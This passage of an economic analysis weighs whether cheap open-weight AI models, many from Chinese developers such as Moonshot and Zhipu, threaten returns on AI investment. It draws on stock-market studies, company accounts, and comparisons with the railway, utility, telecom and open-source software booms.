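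The finance economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer one explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth brings the government much more tax but raises its spending only a little, so good news about AI makes its debt safer and lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this effect, since the price of insurance against an American government default hardly moved around the releases. Their theory could explain the rise in yields around open-weight releases only if investors expected free models to reduce tax revenue, perhaps because AI companies would earn smaller profits.

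The pattern may also be a coincidence of timing. Björkegren had fewer than three years of data, and his sample ends before open-weight models took most of the traffic on OpenRouter. The sample also leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models prompted Wood's warning.

Even if the effect is real, it is too small to threaten data-centre owners directly. An extra 10 basis points on $100 billion of debt costs $100 million a year.

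### Share prices across many releases

Studies that cover more releases find little evidence that strong models regularly hurt AI shares. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around model release dates. Björkegren found that shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024. When the 2025 releases were included, Google and Amazon did slightly better around open-weight releases, and many of these results were too imprecise to rule out chance.

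*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranked companies by how sensitive their shares had been to AI over the previous 13 weeks. In the few days around 29 major AI releases, the most sensitive shares outperformed the least sensitive. The releases include open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, but the paper groups them with closed ones, so the result does not show whether open-weight models had a different effect.

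Customers may be among the winners. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2026) found that, around R1's release, American companies that used generative AI or planned to had an abnormal return of 1.2 percent compared with companies that had little to do with it. The gain was larger for companies short of money and those with secrets to protect, which fits the idea that these companies valued a cheap model they could run themselves.

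A gain of 1.2 percent on companies worth $10 trillion would be $120 billion, about a fifth of Nvidia's loss on 27 January 2025. The S&P 500 fell that day, so listed companies as a group lost more than they gained. Some of the benefit would have gone to consumers and private companies, and share prices would not reflect those gains.

### What investors made of Wood's scenario

Investors may have moved a little towards Wood's view in July 2026. If they thought the bust he describes would halve Nvidia's value, a 4.6 percent fall would mean they had come to think it about nine percentage points more likely. K3's own effect could have been much smaller, since chip shares were already falling and there was other bad news. The losses at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon are closer to what Wood expects, but they are modest for companies whose spending he thinks may never pay off.

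The recovery after R1 counts against him more clearly, since investors had priced in lower demand for chips and then changed their minds, but it does not rule out a slower decline. Open-weight models took months to win most of the traffic on OpenRouter, and no single release can explain that shift. An event window of a few days would miss most of the effect of such a shift on profits.

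## Can Chinese developers afford to keep releasing their models?

An open-weight model stops capping prices once closed models have moved well ahead of it. Wood's warning therefore depends on a steady supply of new free models. Most of the strong ones come from a few Chinese companies, some of which have losses of more than twice their revenue.

### Why give a model away?

A developer that keeps its weights secret can serve only as many customers as its own servers can handle. If it publishes them, hosting firms anywhere can serve the rest. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) gives this as a practical reason for Moonshot to release K3. Foreign customers who would never send data to a Chinese company can also run the model on American servers. Publishing probably helps with recruitment too, because researchers can show their work to everyone in the field, but this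 is hard to measure.

How much a company gains from releasing its models also depends on what else it sells. Alibaba and Tencent run cloud services, so a customer who starts with a free model may go on to rent their servers. Schwartz's *Why China's AI bubble is bursting* (2026) quotes the *Financial Times* describing Chinese developers as "more comfortable giving away the model and charging for access to processing power". Alibaba and Tencent can pay for their models out of other profits for years. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot sell little besides their models, so when they publish weights they create competitors for their main product.

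Beijing has encouraged openness so far. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Xi's next point was about security and control. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Guangming Online, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, makes the official case that free models help poorer countries close an "intelligence gap". It adds that Chinese models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. Downloads may bring influence, but developers earn no money from them.

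### Revenue and losses

Zhipu and MiniMax are listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and publish accounts. The table shows their results for the first half of 2026, with Zhipu's figures converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Revenue left after the cost of sales | 26% | 18% |
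| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $292 million | $293 million |
| Annualised revenue in August | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion |

The half-year figures come from 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, and 卜 (2026), *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. The August figures come from two 2026 Caixin articles, *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* and *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元*.

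Adjusted losses are a better guide to the companies' operations than net losses because they exclude share-based pay and some other items. They grew by 12 percent at Zhipu and 111 percent at MiniMax, even though both companies' net losses shrank. Zhipu's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan from a year earlier, but its research spending rose by 540 million, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

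Revenue has since grown very fast. Zhipu took in almost as much revenue in August as in the whole first half. At their first-half margins and research budgets, Zhipu would need about $2.4 billion of revenue a year to pay for its research, 1.5 times its August rate, and MiniMax would need about $3.3 billion, four times its August rate. Both estimates leave out sales and office costs, and both companies' research budgets are still rising.

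The estimate for Zhipu may still be too pessimistic. 李 reports that its average price for model access roughly doubled between the start of the year and the end of August, while the cost of producing a token fell by about 80 percent. A company that broke even on each token in January would have a 90 percent margin after those changes. Zhipu reported a margin of 24.6 percent for this business, but that is an average over six months in which prices and costs were still changing.

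The losses are also small by the standards of the AI boom. The two companies' adjusted losses for the half-year came to $585 million, about as much as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spend on capital expenditure in seven hours. Investors have been willing to cover these losses. In July Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion, or about $4 billion, by selling new shares, enough to pay for nearly seven years of losses at the first-half rate. It plans to spend the money on training, computing and new products, so the money will probably run out much sooner.

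Moonshot has not published accounts. Wallstreetcn's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue passed $100 million in early March and $300 million by mid-June, before it released K3. Investors valued it at $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and $35 billion after K3's release, and by September it was seeking money at a $50 billion valuation. It raised more than $2 billion in May from backers including China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, and has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing that could raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) attributes a possible second listing in Shanghai partly to the company's need for cash.

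DeepSeek is the clearest example of how little money a popular free model can earn. It accounts for nearly half of all open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, yet its revenue from January to July was about 475 million yuan ($71 million), according to a report in The Information cited by Wallstreetcn. That was ten times its revenue for all of 2025. Investors value DeepSeek at around $74 billion, about 600 times its annualised revenue.

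### Moonshot's shortage of computing

Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July and stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), the company said demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity. It gave priority to existing subscribers and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added servers.

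Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, connects the pause to American export controls, which make it hard for China to get the most advanced AI chips. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told the Associated Press that Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge. But he thought the main reasons were that the company had underestimated K3's popularity and that the model needs an unusual amount of computing. One crowded weekend is weak evidence of a lasting shortage. Anthropic, which can buy the best chips, also ran short in the same quarter and paid heavily for extra computing.

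Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, eight days after the pause, and American hosts could then serve the customers Moonshot had turned away. A chip shortage in China therefore limits Moonshot's earnings from K3 much more than it limits how many people can use the model. The shortage also gives Moonshot a reason to keep publishing weights, provided it can collect some of what the hosts earn.

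### Charging for open weights

Moonshot has started to do that. K3's licence lets anyone use and modify the model, but a company that sells access to models must sign a separate contract if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over twelve months. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始"海外收租"了* reports that some smaller cloud companies have already agreed to share revenue. Moonshot is also asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earn from K3, but China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) describes those talks as early and uncertain to succeed.

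Revenue sharing raises the price cap. If a host owed the developer 30 percent of its revenue and spent $3 to produce a million tokens, it would have to charge at least $4.29 to break even. The hyperscaler in the earlier example, which earned $35 an hour from a server running an open model, would keep $24.50.

K3 hosts do not seem to compete hard on price. More than ten companies sell access to K3, and their costs must differ. Yet Together and Modal charge about the same as Moonshot itself, and DigitalOcean charges only slightly less. Wallstreetcn found no evidence that Moonshot sets a common price. K3 may cost so much to run that hosts have little room to undercut one another.

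Other prices have moved in both directions. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription and its average price for model access, but it also released GLM-5.3-Flash at about a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2.

### Later and more limited releases

Developers can also protect their income by delaying the release of their weights. Moonshot did this with K3, which made it the model's only seller for about eleven days, and it delayed the weights of K3.1 Pro too.

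Security gives developers another reason to hold back their models. MiniMax restricted some abilities of its new M4 model in the public version and will offer them separately to a few approved Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In MiniMax's tests, M4 had broken published encryption schemes and found serious flaws in widely used software. DeepSeek has adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

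MiniMax and DeepSeek present these limits as safety measures, but a delay also gives the developer more time without competing hosts. The government could impose longer delays. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts expected tighter rules as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. Alibaba still published the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 in August, so not all of the largest Chinese models are limited to paid services.

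### Public money and Chinese chips

According to Taboga, Chinese state-guided funds buy shares in AI companies, public money pays for computing centres, and some authorities issue vouchers that cover part of an eligible company's bill for computing, data or model use. This support makes it cheaper to start and run an AI company. Taboga warns that a low price does not prove a subsidy, because good engineering or a decision to sell cheaply would look the same from outside.

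Wood has cited China's energy supply as another advantage. Cheap power probably has little direct effect on prices, since the electricity for an H100 costs only about 6 percent of its rental price. It matters more for chips that need more electricity to do the same work, and when a country has plenty of power but few chips.

Zhipu is moving some of its work to Chinese chips. By August it had put more than 50,000 newly added chips into service, according to a LatePost report listed by Wallstreetcn. Li says the chips are part of the strategy that has lowered Zhipu's costs, but the accounts do not separate their effect from that of better software. The chips also make Zhipu less vulnerable to export controls.

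Public support can also make the losses worse. In *Has China's AI bubble already burst?*, D'Silva (2026) argues that subsidies encouraged too many companies to build similar models and hardware, as they did in solar panels and electric cars, and that price wars followed. If so, state money sustains the supply of cheap models while making it harder for any of their developers to earn a profit.

### The fall in Chinese AI shares

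Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot cover their losses by selling shares, so they depend on the stock market. The STAR 50, an index of AI and semiconductor companies in mainland China, fell by 40 percent in less than four months to late October 2026, losing about $480 billion in value, according to *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

The index had first risen by about 75 percent between April and June, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026), so after the fall it was still about 5 percent higher than at the beginning of April. Its price fell from nearly 250 times the past year's earnings to around 100 times. That ratio fell by more than the index did, which implies that the companies' earnings rose by about half and that the index fell mostly because investors paid less for each yuan of profit.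 The calculation is rough, because the index and the ratio may not have peaked on the same day.

Traders told Reuters that no single event set off the selling. They mentioned high share prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Shares in two makers of optical parts, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, fell about 60 percent from their summer highs, partly because Washington was moving towards such a ban. *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) also cites expensive oil and high American bond yields, which were hurting risky investments everywhere.

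AI developers' losses explain little of this directly. Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, outside the index, and the companies whose shares fell most make chips, optical parts and robots. Cheap models may have had an indirect effect. The *Financial Times*, in the passage Schwartz quotes, wrote that open-weight models had led to "intense price competition" and raised doubts about whether revenue could pay for better models. Wang Zhuo, a fund manager in Shanghai, told Reuters he expected chipmakers and AI suppliers to end up in a price war "just like all other Chinese manufacturers".

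The STAR 50 rose 2.45 percent on 28 October (Sunny K S, *China's AI Stocks Rebound After $480 Billion Rout. Is the Worst Over?*, 2026). After a 40 percent fall, it would need to rise 67 percent to regain its peak. When American technology shares dropped in early November, the broader Shanghai Composite lost only 1.1 percent. International Business Times' *Shanghai Composite Falls 1.1% as Global AI Rout Hits China Tech* (2026) credits state support with limiting the losses.

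Reuters called the crash a bad sign for world markets, but analysts in CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) said it did not necessarily mean trouble for the global market or for China's AI plans. Goldman Sachs still recommends Innolight and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

Hong Hao, of the Hong Kong firm Lotus Asset Management, expects the crash to stop many companies from listing, which could affect Moonshot. Zhipu's shares closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August, a quarter below the price investors paid in July. At that price, Zhipu could still have raised the same $4 billion by selling less than 6 percent of the company, so it would take a much deeper fall to cut off its funding.

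### If some developers stopped

Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. If Moonshot failed, hosts could keep selling K3.1 Pro, which would keep capping the price of tasks it can do. But closed developers earn most of their money on newer tasks, and the cap on those prices would disappear as closed models improved. The hypothetical developer that loses $0.36 billion on a model matched after three months would earn $1.8 billion on one that nobody matched in its twelve-month life.

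The failure of one or two companies would have a much smaller effect. Alibaba and Tencent can keep releasing models through a long slump, and both own stakes in Moonshot, so they might rescue it or hire its researchers. The survivors could also charge more with fewer rivals, which would help them continue.

Several companies outside China publish weights too. OpenAI's gpt-oss models can run on consumer graphics chips, and Google's Gemma models run on anything from phones to cloud servers, so both mainly limit prices for simpler work. Along with the weights, Nvidia publishes the training data and methods for some of its Nemotron models, which helps others build on them. The best-known European supplier is France's Mistral.

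Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, is about six months behind the closed frontier. If every Chinese developer stopped releasing models and American companies kept their present pace, the hypothetical developer would earn $0.36 billion on each model instead of losing that amount. American companies might slow down, however, since Taboga sees their open-weight releases as partly a response to Chinese competition.

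## What happened to investors in earlier technology booms?

Wood has compared AI with the fibre-optic glut of the early 2000s, the airlines and the housing credit crisis of 2008. British railways in the 1840s, American electric utilities in the 1920s and American telecoms in the late 1990s are closer parallels than airlines or housing, because in each case companies spent heavily to build a new kind of infrastructure. People kept using all three for decades, but many of the investors who had funded them took large losses.

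### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened in 1830, and railway shares began a long rise in 1843. Companies needed Parliament's approval for each line, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 2,700 miles of new track in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, when Britain had about 3,000 miles in service. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or 7.3 percent of GDP. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, calculates that the same share of the American economy in 2009 would have been about $1.1 trillion. Elsewhere he puts the whole mania, which lasted about five years, at $4 trillion to $5 trillion on the same scale.

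Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Subscribers to a new company paid a 10 percent deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it. On a £20 share the deposit was £2, so a £2 rise in the price doubled a subscriber's money, but a subscriber who kept the share still owed £18. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that these part-paid shares amplified the boom and let many schemes raise money at the same time. Later demands for the remaining payments helped push prices down. Five technology companies have similarly committed $3 trillion to future purchases and leases before anyone knows how much income these will bring, though the companies can pay far more easily than most Victorian shareholders could.

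Experienced people also made the mistake of investing in Britain's railway boom. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, used Parliament's lists of subscribers to show that merchants had put up 30.7 percent of the capital, while women and clergymen, the stereotypical victims, had put up 1.2 percent.

Railway share prices began to fall in the autumn of 1845, when promoters were announcing hundreds of new lines and a potato blight and poor harvest were weakening the economy. A financial crisis followed in 1847. By then the new lines were opening and competing with the old ones. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, reports that the ten largest railways increased their mileage by 110 percent between 1847 and 1850 but their receipts by only 44 percent, so each mile earned about 31 percent less.

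Campbell and Turner's index of railway shares fell 66 percent between August 1845 and April 1850. Campbell's own index, which covers only railways already running when the boom began, was down 57 percent by the end of 1850. Charlotte Brontë held shares that were originally priced at £50, had once reached £120, and were worth £20 at the end of 1849.

Trains ran on the new track, but there was more of it than needed, so traffic was light. The table uses Odlyzko's figures. Its last column divides each year's revenue, before costs, by all the capital invested up to that point.

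| Year | Miles in service | Capital invested | Revenue | Revenue per mile | Revenue per £100 invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5 million | £6.1 million | £2,499 | £6.90 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £204.4 million | £9.8 million | £1,833 | £4.80 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8 million | £12.7 million | £1,918 | £5.20 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | £297.6 million | £20.5 million | £2,476 | £6.90 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £348.1 million | £26.4 million | £2,530 | £7.60 |

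Investors were right that railways would grow, and revenue doubled in five years, but they had expected far more. Odlyzko calculates that they were implicitly counting on about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852, whereas the railways took in £15 million in 1852. Companies kept building because finishing a line and earning a little was better than abandoning it and earning nothing. In 1850, with share prices near their lowest, they still spent more than in any year before 1845.

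The railway industry had forecasters, called traffic takers, who estimated a line's revenue from the traffic already on nearby roads and canals. Their method had been accurate in the 1830s, but it did not properly account for competition between railways, so rival companies could count the same passengers. Hardly anyone added up the revenue all the lines would need and asked whether the country could provide it. Gartner attempted that calculation for AI, whatever the faults of its estimate.

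The railway boom of the mid-1830s had also misled investors. Shares crashed then too, but a few years later the lines were successful and the crash looked premature. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, puts that boom at the equivalent of about $2 trillion and describes it as wildly speculative and profitable for investors. It is the best historical evidence that a huge building boom can pay, but it also gave investors in 1845 a reason to ignore warnings. Nvidia's shares similarly recovered from the DeepSeek R1 sell-off, and that recovery is an equally poor guide to the next fall.

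Railway revenue per mile had returned to its 1845 level by 1856. The network reached about 24,000 miles, within the range investors had imagined for 1850, but not until the early 1920s. Anyone who bought railway shares in April 1850 paid about a third of the peak price for a claim on the same track. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country but that "commercially, they are great failures".

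Historians disagree about whether the mania was at least good for the country. In *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025), William Quinn, John Turner and Odlyzko are sceptical of the popular view that the losses were worth it because Britain got its railways. Krugman adds that the collapse in construction pushed Britain into a recession. Odlyzko (2016) accepts that the process was wasteful but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse network.

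### American electric utilities in the 1920s

About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920 and about two-thirds in 1930. The companies that supplied it spent roughly 1 percent of GDP a year on construction, much less than the railways did at their peak. Most had a local monopoly that largely protected them from competition, but their owners' borrowing harmed them.

Holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, bought local utilities, and other holding companies then bought those holding companies. Each layer borrowed against the one below. Suppose a utility has $100 million of power stations and wires that earn $8 million a year. It raised $70 million at a fixed cost of 6 percent, so it pays out $4.2 million a year. A holding company owns the other $30 million of the utility. It borrowed $20 million to buy that stake, also at 6 percent, so it pays $1.2 million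 a year in interest. Its shareholders put in the other $10 million and receive the remaining $2.6 million, a return of 26 percent.

If the utility's earnings drop by a quarter, the shareholders' income drops by 77 percent, to $0.6 million. If the earnings drop by a third, the holding company can't pay its interest.

Between 1929 and 1932, during the Depression, the Dow Jones index of utility shares lost nearly nine-tenths of its value, although electricity output fell by only about a seventh. Middle West Utilities, the largest company in the businessman Samuel Insull's group, went into receivership in 1932. The power stations kept running, so customers barely noticed, and household use of electricity grew through the 1930s. A 1935 law led regulators to break up most of the holding companies.

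Utilities recovered while regulators limited their prices and allowed them a steady return, an arrangement that AI companies do not have. The economist William Janeway, in an essay reproduced in englundmacro's *Ai, Britain's 1846 Railway Mania and Tulips* (2025), writes that earlier technological revolutions often matured into either regulated monopolies or markets with a few large sellers. He considers markets with a few large sellers hard to keep stable.

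### Telecoms and optical fibre, 1996 to 2002

Congress opened American telephone markets to competition in 1996. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a Richmond Fed article by Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), traces both the boom and the bust to new rules and new technology, which together made the industry's future very hard to predict. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, a San Francisco Fed study by Doms, reports that capital spending by listed telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, about 1.2 percent of GDP, and fell to $49 billion in 2002.

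The companies that laid long-distance fibre raised their spending the most and then cut it the most. Four firms had national networks in 1990, and ten had them in 2000. Fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles to 320,000 between 1996 and 2000. Over the same period, the best equipment went from sending eight channels of light down one fibre to sending 160, which carried 20 times as much data. A network owner could therefore multiply the capacity of an old cable by changing the equipment at its ends.

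Longer routes and better equipment together could have raised capacity about 45-fold in four years. Traffic was roughly doubling every year, so it grew about 16-fold over the same period. The companies had planned for much faster traffic growth. A chief executive of Level 3, one of the network builders, said that internet traffic would double every three to four months, which would mean at least 4,000-fold growth in four years.

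Most of the new fibre stayed "dark", or unlit. Estimates from the early 2000s commonly put the share in use below 10 percent. Odlyzko puts the cost of the long-distance networks at around $100 billion, and argues that the public could have seen in advance that demand would not cover it. In a New York Fed study, *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, McCarthy also blames over-optimistic profit forecasts in communications for the investment surge of 2000.

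Debt made the losses worse. Telecom companies owed $650 billion and had already defaulted on $14 billion of bonds in the year of InternetNews' report *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, according to that report. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. The Nasdaq Composite, the American share index with the most technology companies, lost nearly 80 percent after its March 2000 peak and took 15 years to regain it, according to The Daily Star's *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble*.

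Buyers then bought the assets for a tiny fraction of what they had cost. Iridium, a satellite-phone company, had invested about $6 billion, and private investors bought it out of bankruptcy for $25 million, according to a telecoms history by Caslon. That is 0.4 cents per dollar invested. Global Crossing listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million. PBS's *Boom and Bust* shows an auction of the property of Winstar, a failed internet provider, where one lot sold for $1,100.

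Low resale prices hurt companies that are still in business. The $100 billion of five-year servers in the earlier example had to earn $26.4 billion a year. If a bankrupt owner sold them for $25 billion while they were still nearly new, the buyer would need only $6.6 billion a year and could undercut everyone who had paid the full price. Open-weight models similarly let companies that did not pay to train a model undercut those that did.

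The customers of the bankrupt networks did well, and cheap bandwidth later carried Netflix and YouTube. Doms also found little sign that American companies outside telecoms and the dotcom start-ups had bought too much technology. Inflation-adjusted investment in computers, software and communications equipment fell by nearly 11 percent in 2001, but it was growing by about 20 percent again in 2003, and productivity rose quickly throughout. So companies can keep benefiting from the capacity they use even when a bust ruins its sellers.

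### Free software and paid software

Customers did not leave for a free product in any of these booms. The nearest precedent for that part of Wood's forecast is open-source software, which anyone may copy, inspect and change. During the 1990s programmers gave away an operating system (Linux), web-server software (Apache) and a database (MySQL) that did much the same job as expensive commercial products. The companies selling those products feared their profits would vanish. Three decades later both open-source and commercial software make money, and Taboga gives four reasons.

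Taboga's first point is that free and paid software often suited different customers. Free software appealed to organisations with their own engineers, which wanted to inspect the code or avoid paying for each user. Others wanted a finished system with training and technical support. Taboga expects the same split in AI because only a small but important group of buyers can turn downloaded weights into a working service. However, everyone else can buy access from a hosting firm, which makes the split less reassuring.

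The second reason is that vendors of paid software stopped relying on licence fees. They sold security, consulting, managed databases and specialised tools alongside the software, much as frontier developers now sell coding agents alongside their models.

Demand also grew enough to support both free and paid products. Free web servers helped create the commercial internet, whose companies then bought paid databases and cloud computing. Taboga thinks this growth more than made up for the value lost in the software that became free.

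Finally, some vendors built businesses on free software. Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, now supports it on its cloud. Amazon sells access to database software it did not write. Oracle, whose main product was a paid database, bought the company that owned MySQL, a free one. A company that controls something scarce, such as computing capacity or the relationship with the customer, gains when the other products its customers need with it get cheaper. In AI, Nvidia and the hyperscalers fit that description best.

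Taboga adds that companies did suffer when their main product became free, though he names none. Sun Microsystems is a clear example. Investors valued it at around $200 billion in 2000, when it sold expensive servers that ran its own version of Unix. Customers moved to Linux on cheaper machines, and Oracle bought Sun in 2010 for $7.4 billion. The dotcom crash also hurt Sun by wiping out many of its customers. Silicon Graphics, which sold similar machines for graphics work, went bankrupt in 2006. Netscape lost its browser business to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which was free but not open-source, so a rich competitor with a closed product can also drive a price to zero.

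Sun and Silicon Graphics had too little else to sell when their operating systems lost their value. Zhipu, MiniMax and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic are in a similar position today.

The comparison with free software has limits. Taboga himself notes that volunteers wrote much of the early free software, whereas companies spend heavily to train open-weight models and publish them for strategic reasons, so they can stop. Running an extra copy of Linux costs almost nothing if the customer already has a computer, but every answer from a free model uses chip time that somebody must pay for. Free models therefore leave more money for the owners of computers than free software did.

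Some commentators instead compare AI with industries that cheaper foreign producers undercut, such as solar panels, one of D'Silva's examples. The solar price war bankrupted manufacturers outside China, such as Germany's SolarWorld, but it also brought down Suntech, once China's best-known producer. Buyers got cheap panels and installed many more of them. If AI followed this course, companies that make models, including Chinese ones, would lose the most, and companies that supply what models need to run would gain business.

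### Perez on frenzy, crash and spread

The economist Carlota Perez set out the best-known theory of these booms in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). In the first half of a revolution, called installation, investors pour money into the new technology and its infrastructure, and share prices stop reflecting profits. This frenzy ends in a crash. Deployment follows a period of reform that Perez calls the turning point. By then the infrastructure is built and cheap to use, established businesses direct investment instead of speculators, and the technology spreads through the whole economy.

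Alhambra Partners' *Weekly Market Pulse*, an investment adviser's newsletter, places AI near the end of the frenzy. Thompson (2026), a journalist who used to think AI was a bubble, is now less sure. In Perez's account, construction runs far ahead of revenue, whereas AI companies are seeing both record spending and a surge in revenue.

The railways weaken Thompson's argument, because their revenue also surged, doubling in five years while investors lost more than half their money. Their capital almost tripled over the same period. For AI, too, revenue growth matters relative to growth in spending. Google Cloud's revenue grew much faster than the railways' did, doubling in the year to September 2026, but Alphabet's capital expenditure rose slightly more, by 114 percent.

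Perez's theory is also hard to test against AI because it doesn't settle whether AI is a late product of the computer revolution or the start of a new revolution. In her scheme, the computer revolution began in the early 1970s and its crash came in 2000, so it should be well past its frenzy phase. The theory gives no dates for a crash in either case.

### Can shares crash without anyone being irrational?

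*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), by the finance economists Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, argues that share prices can fall even when a new technology succeeds. At first, nobody knows how productive the technology will be, and few companies use it. Its failure would do little harm to the wider economy, so investors who own many different shares can accept a low return for bearing the risk. If the technology works, more of the economy adopts it, and its setbacks begin to affect everyone at once. Investors can no longer spread that risk, so they demand a higher return, and share prices fall.

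A simple formula shows how large the effect can be. If a share pays a dividend *D* that grows at a rate *g* every year, and investors require a return *r*, the share is worth *D* / (*r* − *g*). With a dividend of $1 and a required return of 10 percent, the share is worth $12.50 if growth is 2 percent and $50 if growth is 8 percent. Investors who think the two rates are equally likely pay the average, $31.25.

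They then learn that growth will be 5 percent, halfway between, and the share price falls to $20. Uncertainty had raised the price because a share gains more from fast growth than it loses from slow growth, as Pástor and Veronesi had pointed out in earlier work on the Nasdaq boom. If widespread adoption then raises the required return to 12 percent, the price drops to $14.29. The total fall is 54 percent, about as large as the fall in Campbell's railway index, even though nobody made a foolish forecast.

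The theory does not explain the railways well. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, built a daily index of share prices and found little evidence that rising odds of large-scale adoption explained the rise and fall. Campbell's figures are also evidence against the theory. If railway risk had become a risk to the whole economy, investors should have marked down other companies as well, but his index of non-railway shares lost only about 3 percent while railway shares lost 57 percent.

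Campbell argues that investors valued railways the same way they valued other companies and forecast the near future well, but could not foresee the later effects of competition and a weaker economy. He compared railways with other companies in each of 417 weeks. Railway shares looked too expensive in 80 of them, but the excess disappeared once he accounted for how fast dividends actually grew over the next few years. Odlyzko is harsher, because he thinks anyone with a newspaper and basic arithmetic could have worked out that revenue would fall short.

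If AI investors are short-sighted in the way Campbell describes, they have a fair chance of valuing servers correctly, because a server may earn most of its lifetime income within the few years they can forecast. A $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic would be more likely to be wrong, because it depends mainly on profits much further away.

### How large is the AI boom by comparison?

The four largest spenders plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026, a little over 2 percent of the roughly $32 trillion American economy. As a share of the economy, the AI boom is about twice the size of the telecom boom and less than a third the size of the Railway Mania, both at their peaks. The figure is rough because it includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres abroad and leaves out Oracle, the neoclouds and all other companies.

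A much more alarming estimate came in October 2025 from Julien Garran of the British research firm MacroStrategy Partnership, who put the misallocation of capital at 17 times that of the dotcom boom and four times that of the 2000s housing bubble. He did not calculate this by adding up spending on AI, although many headlines described it as the size of the AI bubble.

Garran started from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's idea that lending below a natural rate of interest leads to bad investment. In Garran's version, companies invest capital efficiently when the average corporate borrower pays an interest rate about two percentage points above the economy's growth rate, before adjusting for inflation. If the economy grows by 5 percent a year, borrowers should pay about 7 percent. When they pay less, money goes into projects that would not be worthwhile at that rate. Garran used the shortfall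 to estimate how much capital had been misallocated, as a share of GDP, and compared the result with earlier episodes.

His total therefore covers far more than data centres, including housing, offices, venture capital and digital collectibles, all of which grew during a decade of low interest rates. It also depends heavily on the two-point rule, since a smaller margin would shrink the shortfall in every year. It is an odd measure for companies that have bought most of their equipment with their own cash, because their spending depends less on typical borrowing costs. The total may be a reasonable warning about low interest rates, but it doesn't measure how much of the AI investment will be lost.

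### AI against the earlier booms

We can compare AI in 2026 with earlier technology booms on the features that determined how much investors lost and how much was left for others to use.

| | Railways, 1840s | Electric utilities, 1920s | Telecoms, 1996–2002 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset life | Many decades | Decades | About 25 years for fibre | 3 to 6 years for chips, about 20 for buildings |
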